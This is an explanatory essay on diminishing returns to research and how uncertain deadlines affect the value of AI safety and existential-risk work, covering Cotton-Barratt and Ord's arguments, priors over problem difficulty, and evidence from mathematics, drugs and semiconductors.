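# Diminishing returns and the timing of safety research: when an extra unit of work is worth more

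## One more unit of work, a total and a deadline

Research on a hard problem usually meets diminishing returns because researchers try the most promising ideas first, so each further year of work tends to add less than the year before. When a solution is needed by an unknown date, an extra year of work therefore adds more if the date comes early than if it comes late, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. Since 2014, people who set priorities for research on large-scale dangers, especially the safety of advanced AI, have argued over how much this should change what they work on.

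Suppose two problems matter equally and look equally hard. By the time the world needs an answer to each, researchers will have put 100 researcher-years into the first and 10,000 into the second. A researcher-year is a year of work by one person of typical quality, or the money to pay for it. A donor can afford one more and has to choose which problem to put it into.

An extra year of work raises the total by 1 per cent on the first problem and by a hundredth of 1 per cent on the second. The value of those increases depends on how the chance of success rises with effort. If each doubling of the work adds ten percentage points to that chance, a pattern known as logarithmic returns, the extra year adds about 0.14 percentage points on the first problem and about 0.0014 on the second. The same person, working equally well, therefore adds a hundred times as much on the first problem. The gap would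 be smaller if returns diminished more slowly and larger if they diminished faster.

The marginal value of work is the gain from one more unit, given all the other work that people will do. It is easy to confuse with the average value. Suppose that 100 researcher-years give the first problem a 20 per cent chance of a solution. By the same doubling rule, 10,000 researcher-years give the second a chance of about 86 per cent. Each year of work on the second problem has added 0.0086 percentage points on average, but the next year will add only a sixth of that. A donor who funds the second field because of its record, expecting new money to do as well as the old, will overestimate the effect by a factor of six and choose the worse of the two options.

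### Counting the work that others will do

Most of the 10,000 years of work in the example is still to come. The figure is the problem's total effort, which means all the relevant work that anyone does on it, past and future, up to the deadline. A contribution made today is judged against this total, even though it includes work that nobody has started.

If both fields are young and each has 20 researcher-years behind it, they look equally neglected on past work alone. A newcomer to the second field may well find an easy result in her first months, and it will feel like a large contribution. But without her, someone else would have found it, perhaps five years later and still decades before anyone needs it. So her early work frees a later colleague to spend a year on something harder. The field reaches its deadline with 10,001 researcher-years of work instead of 10,000, and her year is in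 effect the last one, however early she works.

This assumes that her arrival does not change what the others do. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), where he calls it "unresponsive funding". He points out that good early work may instead persuade others that the area is worthwhile, or may use up the best opportunities and send other funders elsewhere. If a year of work today leads to ten more years of work later, most of its value lies in those ten years, which the sum above leaves out.

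Not every hour of work related to a problem belongs in the total, either. A large commercial effort may produce only a little work that helps with safety. Cotton-Barratt (2015) therefore weights all resources by their relevance before adding them up in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*.

Funders often ask how neglected a problem is, and they usually answer by looking up current spending or counting current staff. The forum note *Neglectedness should account for AI labour* points out that the word "neglected" invites people to overlook future work. Its example is infinite ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with infinitely large worlds. Hardly anyone works on it now, but if AI systems will eventually do the work, the total is large and a philosopher's year today adds little to it. The note suggests asking instead whether a problem is "non-puntable", meaning that people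 cannot safely leave it for later. A deadline can make a problem non-puntable.

### What a deadline changes

A deadline here means the date by which the world needs a solution; work finished afterwards does not help. Many research problems have no such date. If a problem is solvable and people keep working on it, they will probably solve it eventually, and extra work mostly brings the solution forward. According to Cotton-Barratt, if a field is putting in R units of work a year when the solution arrives, one extra unit brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. In a field of 500 researchers, an extra researcher-year brings it forward by about seventeen and a half hours.

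A gain of seventeen hours can be worthwhile. Cotton-Barratt uses nuclear fusion as an example, guessing that annual spending is $5 billion, that a working reactor design would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times what it is so far. On those figures, each extra dollar returns about $22 to society by getting everyone fusion slightly earlier.

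When there is a deadline, an extra year of work is valuable only because it slightly raises the chance of having the answer in time. An answer that arrives ten years before the deadline does no more good than one that arrives the day before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related distinction in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 29* summarises. He treats a discovery as moving information to an earlier date. That matters little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will be better placed to answer anyway, but it matters a great deal for questions about AI safety.

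A deadline can be an event rather than a fixed date. Pre-release tests of a new AI model are due by launch day, whenever the developer decides that is. A safety technique may be due when AI systems reach a certain level of ability, which could be next year or years away.

### Where the argument came from

The argument about uncertain deadlines developed at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 and that closed in April 2024. The institute studied existential risks, which Bostrom defined as those that threaten to cause the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroy most of its potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) quote and then refine this definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. Deadlines for such risks are unusually strict because a safeguard is useless if it is discovered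 after the catastrophe. The staff also had a standing interest in marginal value. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls early discussions of how to choose topics, and a shared view that many worthy ones were best left to other people or to the future.

In July 2014 Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked which kinds of work are worth more early and which late. Based on a survey of experts, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years off, and called that a long time. Within days a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether it was. If AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after the twentieth year, then anyone working now supplies a larger share of the total in the ten-year case. Cotton-Barratt developed the same thought in the 2015 report, which applied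 it to AI. The report took its model of diminishing returns from an earlier post on what to expect from research when nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. Ord added a postscript to the essay crediting Cotton-Barratt with "a major additional reason" for early research. The matter is still disputed, and the title of a January 2026 Forethought piece, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, gives one side.

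### Two questions about timing

Ord and Cotton-Barratt both wrote about timing, but the word covers two separate questions, and much of the later discussion is hard to follow if you treat them as one.

One question is when to do a given kind of work. A foundation with a fixed sum could pay for technical research now and recruitment in ten years, or the reverse. Ord addressed this question in an essay, and broadly recommended building up people, money and understanding first and leaving most of the direct research until the danger was nearer and easier to make out.

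The other question is which possible deadline the work should aim at. The work may well happen today in either case, but it would prepare for a different future. Cotton-Barratt's report compares AI that arrives within twenty years with AI that arrives in the five or so decades after that. Somebody preparing for the earlier period might guess at the design of the machines and try to solve a specific problem for that design, such as how to give a machine the values its makers intend. The later period leaves time to spend years persuading students to enter the field.

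The advice to "work early" is ambiguous because it can mean starting soon or preparing for an early deadline. A professor who trains a student today may be preparing for a deadline in 2050, while a donor who expects a deadline in 2035 may still wait until 2031 to give.

They are still linked, because nobody who takes up the subject in 2040 can help with a deadline in 2035. Cotton-Barratt writes that many people will be able to work on the late risks, "but only we are in a position to mitigate early risks". A reason to care about early deadlines is therefore also a reason to do some direct research sooner than Ord's essay had recommended, and Cotton-Barratt draws both conclusions.

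### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Returns diminish. The more total effort a problem receives before its deadline, the less one more unit of work adds to the chance of solving it.
2. The deadline is uncertain. It may come early or late, and neither possibility is negligible.
3. If the deadline comes early, people will have done less relevant work by then than if it comes late.
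4. Work can aim at one case. Some of it would help mainly if the deadline is early, and some mainly if it is late.

If the early case turns out to be the real one, a unit of work aimed at it achieves more than a unit aimed at the late case would achieve if that case were real. The early case therefore deserves more work than its probability and importance alone would justify.

The opening example fits this pattern if its two problems are treated as one problem with two possible deadlines. Suppose the early date, with 100 researcher-years of work behind it, has a probability of one in ten, and the late date, with 10,000, has a probability of nine in ten. A year of work aimed at the early date adds 0.14 percentage points one time in ten, or 0.014 on average. A year aimed at the late date adds 0.0014 points nine times in ten, or 0.0013 on average. Work aimed at the early date is therefore worth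 about eleven times as much, even though that date is less likely. The hundredfold gap in total effort keeps the arithmetic easy but probably makes the argument look stronger than it is. When Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for the corresponding ratio in AI safety, their answers ran from 1.4 to 30.

The second premise is a modest one. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive late than early. The argument was interesting because it gave people who held that view a reason to prepare for an early arrival, even though they did not expect one.

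There are two reasons for the third premise. An early deadline leaves fewer years for research, and if the field is growing, those years may also have fewer researchers than later ones. A field with a constant 100 researchers does 1,000 researcher-years of work in ten years and 4,000 in forty, a ratio of four. If it starts with 100 and grows by 10 per cent a year, the totals are about 1,600 and 44,000, a ratio of nearly 28.

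As for the fourth, the EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives an example from outside AI. If climate change does enormous damage within the next decade, the cause will probably be a feedback that scientists have not foreseen, whereas damage late in the century could come from the steady accumulation of emissions. Looking for unforeseen feedbacks and cutting emissions are different jobs. If one piece of work would help equally in both cases, nobody has to choose, and the argument doesn't help decide how to direct that work.

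This conclusion is comparative and does not imply that most effort should go to the early case, because the probability of each case still counts in full. If the chance of the early deadline in the example were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the same arithmetic would favour the late case by ten to one.

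## How the chance of solving a problem changes with total effort

The opening example assumed that every doubling of the work adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. This pattern can come purely from not knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose the problem has a fixed but unknown difficulty D, meaning that researchers solve it once they have done D units of work and get no useful result before then. If they will have done x units by the deadline, their chance of solving it by then is the probability that D is at most x.

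One more unit of work takes the total from x to x + 1, and it makes the difference only if D lies between the two. The marginal chance of success at x is therefore the probability density of D at x, which is roughly the probability that D lies in that one-unit stretch. Returns diminish where this density falls as x grows and increase where it rises. The model treats every unit of work as equally good, so the shape of the curve comes entirely from beliefs about D and doesn't depend on researchers trying their best ideas first.

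Economists had a version of the model by 1971, when Kamien and Schwartz used it to study how a firm should pace its research. *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) extended their results. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to choosing between causes in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He was considering questions that people need to answer only once and that are unlike anything whose cost they have estimated before, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it isn't this kind of problem, because a planner can estimate how much it would cost.

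### Not knowing the order of magnitude

By Cotton-Barratt's rough test, you are ignorant of a problem's difficulty, D, if there is no figure X for which you would put more than a 30 per cent probability on D lying between X and 10X. Someone that unsure has beliefs that look smooth and spread out on a logarithmic scale, where 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. The simplest approximation is a log-uniform distribution, which gives the same probability to every doubling of D between a lowest plausible difficulty, a, and a highest, b. Its graph on the logarithmic scale is a box.

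The width of the box, w, is ln b − ln a. By the time total effort reaches x, researchers have covered the part from ln a to ln x, so

chance of success by x = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

and differentiating with respect to x gives

marginal chance at x = 1/(xw).

If a = 10 and b = 100,000 researcher-years, then w = ln 10,000 = 9.21. The chance of success is 25 per cent at 100 researcher-years, 50 per cent at 1,000 and 75 per cent at 10,000. Each doubling of total effort adds 7.5 percentage points. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 points when the total is 100 and about 0.011 when it is 1,000.

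The ten points per doubling in the opening example correspond to a narrower box, where w = 6.93 and the highest difficulty is about a thousand times the lowest. Changing the width multiplies every marginal value by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ratio between the marginal values at two totals for the same problem. An extra unit is worth ten times as much at 100 as at 1,000 in either box, provided both totals lie inside it.

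The width of the range matters when comparing problems, though less than one might expect. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, takes a 10 per cent chance of success per doubling of effort as a baseline and argues that most problems are within a factor of ten of it. A problem ten times easier to make progress on would be certain to be solved at the next doubling. For each doubling to add only one percentage point, the range from a to b would have to span a hundred doublings, which makes b about 10³⁰ times a. Hardly anyone is that unsure how much work a research project needs. If you expect so little from a doubling, you probably have some other reason, such as doubt that the problem has a solution at all.

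### Planning beforehand and updating after failure

These figures suit someone planning before the work starts. Once researchers have put in z units and failed, D must be larger than z. The planner can cut off the part of the box below z and scale up the rest so that the probabilities again add to one. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then

1 / (z(ln b − ln z)).

After 1,000 researcher-years without a solution, this comes to about 0.022 percentage points. That is twice the 0.011 expected at the outset, because the failure has ruled out half of the original probability.

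For a donor with a deadline, the value of an extra unit of work depends on the total the field will eventually reach. The marginal chance of success is then 1/(x(ln b − ln z)), where x is that final total and z is the effort that has already failed. If 100 researcher-years have failed and the field will reach 10,000, one more adds about 0.0014 percentage points. Past failure multiplies the value of an extra unit by the same factor at every later total, so it doesn't change how an early deadline compares with a late one. In response to a related worry, Cotton-Barratt accepts that an extra $100 will obviously not deliver fusion today, but points out that the period in which nobody expects success has little effect on what the money eventually achieves.

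Beyond b/e, or about 37,000 researcher-years in the example, the formula gives a rising chance that the next unit of work will succeed, because success must come by 100,000 researcher-years and less and less of that range remains. In practice, few people would become more hopeful after 90,000 researcher-years without success, and they would decide instead that b had been set too low.

A Pareto distribution avoids this because it has no upper limit. After z units of work have failed, the probability that D exceeds a larger figure x is (z/x)^α, and the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z. A smaller α puts more probability on very high difficulties. The chance of a solution before total effort doubles is 50 per cent if α is 1 and about 7 per cent if α is 0.1.

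The argument for the Pareto distribution assumes that you know nothing about the scale of D, so your beliefs should have the same shape whether you measure work in hours or decades. Only power laws, in which the density is proportional to x raised to a fixed power, keep their shape when the units change. Cutting a power law off at z, to account for the work that has failed, gives a Pareto distribution, as long as the density falls fast enough. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed this distribution for the time until researchers can see a clear path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument does not determine α, and Cotton-Barratt could only suggest estimating it from a broad class of solved problems.

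The same curve can also arise when every unit of work has the same unknown chance of success. Each failure is then evidence that the chance is small. Laplace studied a simple case two centuries ago, with draws from an urn that holds an unknown mixture of black and white balls. If every mixture is equally likely at first and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that in continuous time this kind of uncertainty leads to a power-law tail with α = 1. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, takes a similar approach to AGI. It starts from little more than the years, researchers and computing power that had gone into the search without success by the end of 2020.

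Under both the Pareto and the box, the chance that the next unit of work solves the problem is roughly proportional to 1/z, but the two differ more at totals far beyond z. Looking ahead from z, the Pareto gives a marginal chance at total x of αz^α/x^(α+1). With α = 1, an extra unit at ten times the total is worth a hundredth as much as one at z, compared with a tenth under the box. Logarithmic returns are therefore the cautious assumption for anyone arguing that early deadlines deserve extra weight.

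Failure can also be weaker evidence of difficulty than any of these formulas imply. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who invents approaches without knowing which are sound. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, however easy the problem is. Suppose half of all approaches are sound, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a sound approach succeeds at twice the rate if the problem is easy. As the researcher keeps failing with a single approach, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50 to about 55 per cent, then falls back towards 50 as a flawed approach becomes the likelier explanation. Wu finds that the best plan involves returning to abandoned approaches as failures on other approaches make the problem itself look harder. A count of the total units spent doesn't distinguish between work on one approach and work spread over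 several.

### When the next unit is worth more than the last

The box-shaped distribution has sharp cutoffs, which few real beliefs have. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the difficulty D follows a bell curve, is often more natural. Cotton-Barratt left open in 2014 how this distribution would affect returns, but the answer is easy to work out. If the median difficulty is m and the standard deviation of ln D is σ, the density of D peaks at m × e^(−σ²). Returns increase until total effort reaches that point and diminish beyond it.

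Suppose the median is 1,000 researcher-years. If σ is 2, D has a 95 per cent chance of lying between about 20 and 50,000 researcher-years, and marginal value peaks near 18. If σ is 0.5, the 95 per cent interval narrows to about 375 to 2,700, and the peak is near 780. The table gives the percentage points that one more researcher-year adds in both cases and for the box from 10 to 100,000, which has the same median.

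| Total effort | Log-uniform | Log-normal, σ = 2 | Log-normal, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.15 | below 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.00002 |
| 300 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | below 0.00001 |

Between 100 and 10,000 units, the box is a fair approximation of the wide log-normal, staying within a factor of two of it. Under the narrow log-normal, marginal value rises about four-thousandfold between 100 and 1,000 units and then falls steeply. The chance of success therefore follows an S-curve as effort increases, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

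The wide log-normal also gives an S-curve, but returns to extra work have stopped increasing by the time the chance of success reaches 2 per cent. With σ = 0.5, they increase until the chance is 31 per cent. Even σ = 2 fails Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, since it puts about 44 per cent of the probability in the tenfold range around the median. Passing the test requires a σ of about 3, and returns then start to diminish after 0.12 researcher-years, or about six weeks of one person's work.

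There is some evidence that ordinary projects follow the log-normal pattern. *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) analysed records of research and development that American defence contractors carried out on their own account. The durations of completed projects were approximately log-normal. For a development project still under way, the chance of finishing rose for about a year and a half and then declined. Firms' forecasts of completion dates were least accurate for basic research and most accurate for development, as one would expect if σ is larger for research. But the typical project took only about a year and a half of one person's time, and firms had presumably chosen projects they expected to finish, so the data provide little evidence about the spread for a problem that might take 100,000 years of work.

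Returns also rise when a task needs a known minimum amount of work. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a task has a predictable part that takes 1,000 units and another part of unknown difficulty. If the unknown part follows the box above, the task needs at least 1,010 units. At that total, the chance of success added by one more unit jumps from zero to about 1.1 percentage points, and by 2,000 units it has fallen to 0.011. Commenting on Kwa's post, Cotton-Barratt gave COVID-19 vaccines as a real example. When the disease appeared, going from $1 million to $2 million could not have solved the problem, because the money would never have covered distribution to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have solved it.

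Sometimes people already have a slow method that is sure to work but don't know whether a faster one exists. Suppose the slow method takes between 90,000 and 110,000 units of work, and there is an even chance that a faster one exists, with its difficulty spread over the same box as before. Returns look logarithmic over a wide range of total effort, at half their earlier level. But once the total reaches 90,000, each unit also has a chance of completing the slow method, and its value rises roughly fiftyfold. If a field's total effort will fall a little short of that point, people should value extra work much more than they would if they judged by the field's long record of diminishing returns.

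The problem may also be impossible. If the probability that a solution exists is q, then before work starts, the chance of success from each unit of effort is multiplied by q, and the shape of the curve stays the same. Failure then lowers q. If q starts at one half in the box example, it falls to a third after 1,000 failed researcher-years and to a fifth after 10,000. The chance that the next unit succeeds after 1,000 failures is about 0.007 percentage points instead of 0.022. An initial 10 per cent chance that the problem is impossible is also enough to remove the odd rise near the top of the box. In Wu's model, a researcher who thinks the problem may be impossible eventually stops inventing new approaches, but one who is sure it is at worst very hard never stops.

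### Spreading effort or concentrating it

How much people know about difficulty therefore affects how they should divide their effort. Suppose a funder has 600 researcher-years to allocate between two equally valuable problems that nobody else is working on. If the difficulty of each follows the box from 10 to 100,000, an equal split gives each a 37 per cent chance of being solved, while putting everything into one gives that one a 44 per cent chance and the other none, so splitting is clearly better. If both follow the narrow log-normal, splitting gives each a chance of less than 1 per cent, while concentrating gives one of them a 15 per cent chance. In that second case, a funder who has only 100 researcher-years and expects no help should probably fund neither.

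The same point limits the argument about deadlines, whose first premise fails where an S-curve is getting steeper. With the narrow log-normal, suppose total effort will be 300 researcher-years if the deadline comes early and 1,000 if it comes late. An extra researcher-year is then worth more than five times as much in the late case, because a solution by the early date is very unlikely with or without it. The premise is safe when we are very uncertain about the problem's difficulty, but it can fail when we know the difficulty fairly precisely.

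People can easily mistake a best guess for such knowledge. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a 2024 post by the forum writer finm, describes the common appeal that the world is not on track to solve a problem but one more push would do it. Suppose the best guess is that the problem takes 1,000 researcher-years, the world will supply 950, and a group can add 100. If the guess is exactly right, the group's work makes the difference. If the true state of knowledge is the box, the work raises the chance of solving the problem by 1.1 percentage points. finm recommends a "moderate fatalism", in which people accept that they will probably not make the difference but do the work anyway because the small chance justifies it.

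Cotton-Barratt replied that a point estimate can also mislead in the other direction. If the world will supply only 500 researcher-years, the same group of 100 seems useless, because the total of 600 is still short of 1,000. With the box, the group adds 2.0 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem.

Whether uncertainty is good or bad for a project also depends on the deadline. As finm notes, someone with a fixed budget should prefer a project that the budget is known to cover over one with the same expected cost but a wide spread of possible costs. Grossman and Shapiro find that a firm with no deadline does better with the riskier of two projects of equal expected difficulty. The firm gains more when the work turns out short than it loses when the work turns out long, because the extra costs of a long project come later and so count for less today.

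### What supports a flat prior

The log-uniform distribution is convenient, and the main argument for it is that the user knows very little. It cannot cover all orders of magnitude, because its total probability would not add up to one. Ord makes a similar point about the Pareto distribution that follows from knowing nothing. Once someone learns anything more about the kind of thing in question, the distribution generally won't remain a power law. He also warns that when α is 1 or less, the expected value is infinite and depends entirely on extreme cases that nobody has observed. For research, this means the expected effort needed to find a solution can be meaningless even when the chance of success at a given total effort is sensible.

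Data on how long hard problems have taken might replace the assumption. Kwa cites the proof times of mathematical conjectures. If a roughly constant share of open conjectures is settled each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, then each doubling of total effort settles a similar share of those still open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled. A constant settlement rate of 1 per cent a year fitted the data reasonably well. They estimated that the number of mathematicians grew by about 2 per cent a year. These figures imply a Pareto distribution in total mathematical effort with α of about 0.5, or about a 29 per cent chance that a doubling settles any given open conjecture.

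That is a weak basis for a prior. The total covers all of mathematics, with no record of how much work went into each conjecture, and the list probably omits many that mathematicians settled within a few decades. Hisano and Sornette also tried log-normal and two other distributions and could not tell which fitted best. They concluded that the growth of the profession essentially hides the true pattern. The data are compatible with logarithmic returns but also with many other patterns, so the box remains a starting point for people who lack better information, such as a known minimum amount of work or a fallback method.

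### Solutions that come in pieces

The threshold at D is also a simplification. Researchers differ in ability and sometimes get lucky, which blurs the threshold but matters little if D is already uncertain by a factor of thousands. The threshold also ignores partial solutions, which is a more serious limitation. It suits a proof, which may be worth little if one step is missing, but not a safety test, which is worth having even if it catches only half of all dangerous faults. If a problem divides into parts that are useful separately, each part has its own D and the returns depend on how those values are distributed, so the problem is more like a research field. Solving several parts may still reveal little about how hard the rest are, since one part can contain nearly all the difficulty.

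*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how fast to develop AI. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge, and each equal addition cuts the remaining hazard, the rate at which catastrophe arrives, by the same proportion, with no threshold. With the values the model uses, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. If every month does equally well, the first removes 8.3 per cent of the original hazard and the thirteenth only 2.9 per cent, because about a third of the hazard is left by then. Measured as a share of the original hazard, returns diminish from the start.

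Returns to research need not diminish when measured by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the total hazard over the dangerous period is H, that chance is e^(−H). Suppose the research is complete before the period begins, and each month of it cuts H by the same small proportion. Each month then raises the chance of survival by an amount proportional to H × e^(−H), which is largest when H is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 per cent. While the chance of survival is below 37 per cent, each month of research does more good than the month before, because halving an overwhelming danger still leaves disaster very likely.

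## Diminishing returns across a research field, and the evidence for them

A research field contains many problems of very different difficulty, and researchers will solve some of them at almost any level of effort. For a single problem of unknown difficulty, the logarithmic curve described only a planner's expectations, because researchers either solve the problem or don't. Across a field the luck averages out, and Cotton-Barratt argues that actual results should follow roughly the same curve. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of a field's total effort produces roughly the same additional benefit.

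The law holds only if the difficulties of the field's problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. The benefits must also not be too heavy-tailed, meaning that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. If one is, the field behaves like a single problem, and the curves for a problem of unknown difficulty apply instead.

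Take a field with 20 problems in each tenfold range of difficulty, whose researchers start with the easiest. The 20 problems that need between 10 and 100 researcher-years each will take about 800 researcher-years altogether. The next 20, which need between 100 and 1,000 each, will take about 8,000. Both groups bring roughly the same benefit, so the field has to multiply its total effort by ten to repeat its earlier gain. If r is total effort and c is a constant for the field, then

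benefit = c ln r + a constant

and one more unit of work adds c/r.

### How researchers choose problems

Researchers rarely know exactly which problems are easiest. If they knew the benefit and difficulty of every problem, they would start with the one with the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. These ratios would also span several orders of magnitude, so returns would again be roughly logarithmic, as long as benefits varied less widely than difficulties. Researchers who knew neither the benefits nor the difficulties might work on every problem at once with equal effort. Real fields are somewhere between these extremes.

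Cotton-Barratt used a spreadsheet to see how much ignorance changes the result. His imaginary field has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of work and each of the others takes 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hardest takes 125 units and the whole set takes 2,610. Researchers who work on all the problems in parallel solve 16 with the first 200 units and 58 with the first 1,000. Between 200 and 1,000 units, the return on an extra unit falls by a factor of about 4, where the law predicts 5. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it falls by a factor of about 1.4, where the law predicts 2.

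The decline is slower because each solved problem leaves more effort for those that remain. If the field has 200 problems with the same spacing, the last factor is 1.9, close to what the law predicts. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the effect is mostly an artefact of the model, since the list of open questions in a real field usually grows as people work.

If researchers in the same 100-problem field took the easiest problems first, they would solve 49 with 200 units of work and 80 with 1,000. The return on an extra unit would fall to about 22 per cent of its earlier value. So knowing which problems are easy triples early output but makes little difference to how fast returns diminish.

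The law implies that exponentially growing effort produces steady progress, which is easier to check than the law itself. If total effort grows at a continuous rate g, then r = r₀e^(gt), and the benefit after t years is c ln r₀ + cgt plus a constant, so it rises by cg a year. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, investment in medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3 per cent of extra effort then adds 0.6 months, and each doubling, which takes about 23 years, adds about 14 months.

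### Steepness

Logarithmic returns are one case of a more general pattern, in which the marginal value of work is proportional to 1/r^η, where r is the total work done so far and η is the steepness. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic, and doubling the total halves the value of an extra unit. If η is 0.5, doubling the total cuts that value by 29 per cent, and if η is 0, the value never falls.

The gap in the opening example is hundredfold at the assumed steepness of 1, but would be only tenfold at 0.5. For Cotton-Barratt's parallel researchers, the steepness is about 0.84 between 200 and 1,000 units and about 0.5 between 1,000 and 2,000.

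Steepness is constant if the opportunities to spend money on a cause follow a Pareto distribution and donors always take the best one remaining. Under a Pareto distribution, the amount donors could spend at a value per dollar of v or better is proportional to 1/v^p, for some fixed p. Once donors have spent r in total, r is therefore proportional to 1/v^p, where v is the value of the next dollar. That value is proportional to 1/r^(1/p), so the steepness is 1/p. If halving the minimum value per dollar that donors accept doubles the amount they can spend, p is 1 and returns are logarithmic. If halving it much more than doubles that amount, returns are flatter.

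The formula fails when almost no work has been done. If the steepness is 1 or more, it implies that the first stretch of spending has infinite total benefit, so it can hold only over some range of spending well above zero.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published a steepness of 0.375 for the opportunities that the charity evaluator GiveWell finds, mostly in global health. At that steepness, doubling expected funding lowers the value of the last dollar by 23 per cent. Open Philanthropy expected returns to diminish more steeply in research and advocacy, closer to logarithmically, because those depend more on people and less on buying commodities. This expectation was a prior with no measurements to support it. Another reason not to apply the 0.375 to research is that a discovery needs to be made only once, while a mosquito net wears out and has to be replaced.

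### Counts of discoveries and drugs

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially, and he inferred that the returns to those resources are logarithmic. He argued that this happens because each further step needs more powerful instruments. Cotton-Barratt reached the same prediction from the spread of difficulties before he came across Rescher's work, which makes the agreement somewhat more impressive. But the count of first-rate discoveries depends on someone's judgment, and if that person expects every decade to have its share, the count will be steady even if the actual rate of progress changes.

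Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the logarithmic rule by comparing the number of first-rate contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of people working in them. The rule fitted once the disciplines were mature. In their early phases, the number of first-rate contributors grew more nearly as the square root of the workforce (a steepness of 0.5), so four times as many people produced twice as many first-rate contributors. The ratio also fluctuated strongly over time, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science advances in cycles.

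The same study found constant or even increasing returns in mathematics when it counted new formulas, theorems and axioms, which grew at least in proportion to the number of mathematicians. But first-rate contributors became a smaller share of mathematicians. Whether such data show diminishing returns depends on how important a contribution must be to be counted.

Drug approvals offer a measure of progress that doesn't depend on historians' judgment. In the United States, new drugs have accumulated at a roughly steady rate despite exponentially growing spending, as the logarithmic law predicts. But Cotton-Barratt doubts that the depletion of easy discoveries is the whole reason. Stricter regulators may demand larger trials, and a new drug has to improve on the good drugs already available. Either would raise the cost of an approval even if promising molecules were as easy to find as ever.

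### Research productivity in industry

The best-known evidence is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides a technology's rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it. This ratio falls in almost every industry and product the paper examines. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

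The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divides it by the average pay of male graduates to get the "effective" number of researchers, meaning the number the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35 per cent a year. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every decade.

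The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. It is eightfold if each firm's spending counts only in proportion to its share of patents in semiconductors. It is 347-fold for Intel alone, but this mostly reflects Intel's growth, since the company did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. A fall of at least eightfold in 43 years is hard to attribute to a counting error.

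These data fit the logarithmic law if benefit is measured by the number of doublings in transistors per chip. Total effort grew exponentially and the doublings arrived at a steady rate, about five for each doubling of effort. If benefit is measured by the number of transistors per chip, however, the same data show steeply increasing returns, since that number grew about three-million-fold while effort grew 18-fold. The steepness of a field's returns is therefore defined only for a chosen unit of benefit. For research with a deadline, that unit is usually the chance of a solution or the size of the remaining danger, and these may not change at the same rate as a technical measure.

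Economists disagree about how far the finding extends beyond particular technologies. American productivity growth has been roughly flat while research spending has risen, and many take this to mean that ideas in general are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use 45 years of data on patenting by all US firms to split that relationship into two steps, from research to patents and from patents to productivity growth. They find in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that patents per unit of research input have risen, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. The growth that firms achieve apart from their patents has weakened. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

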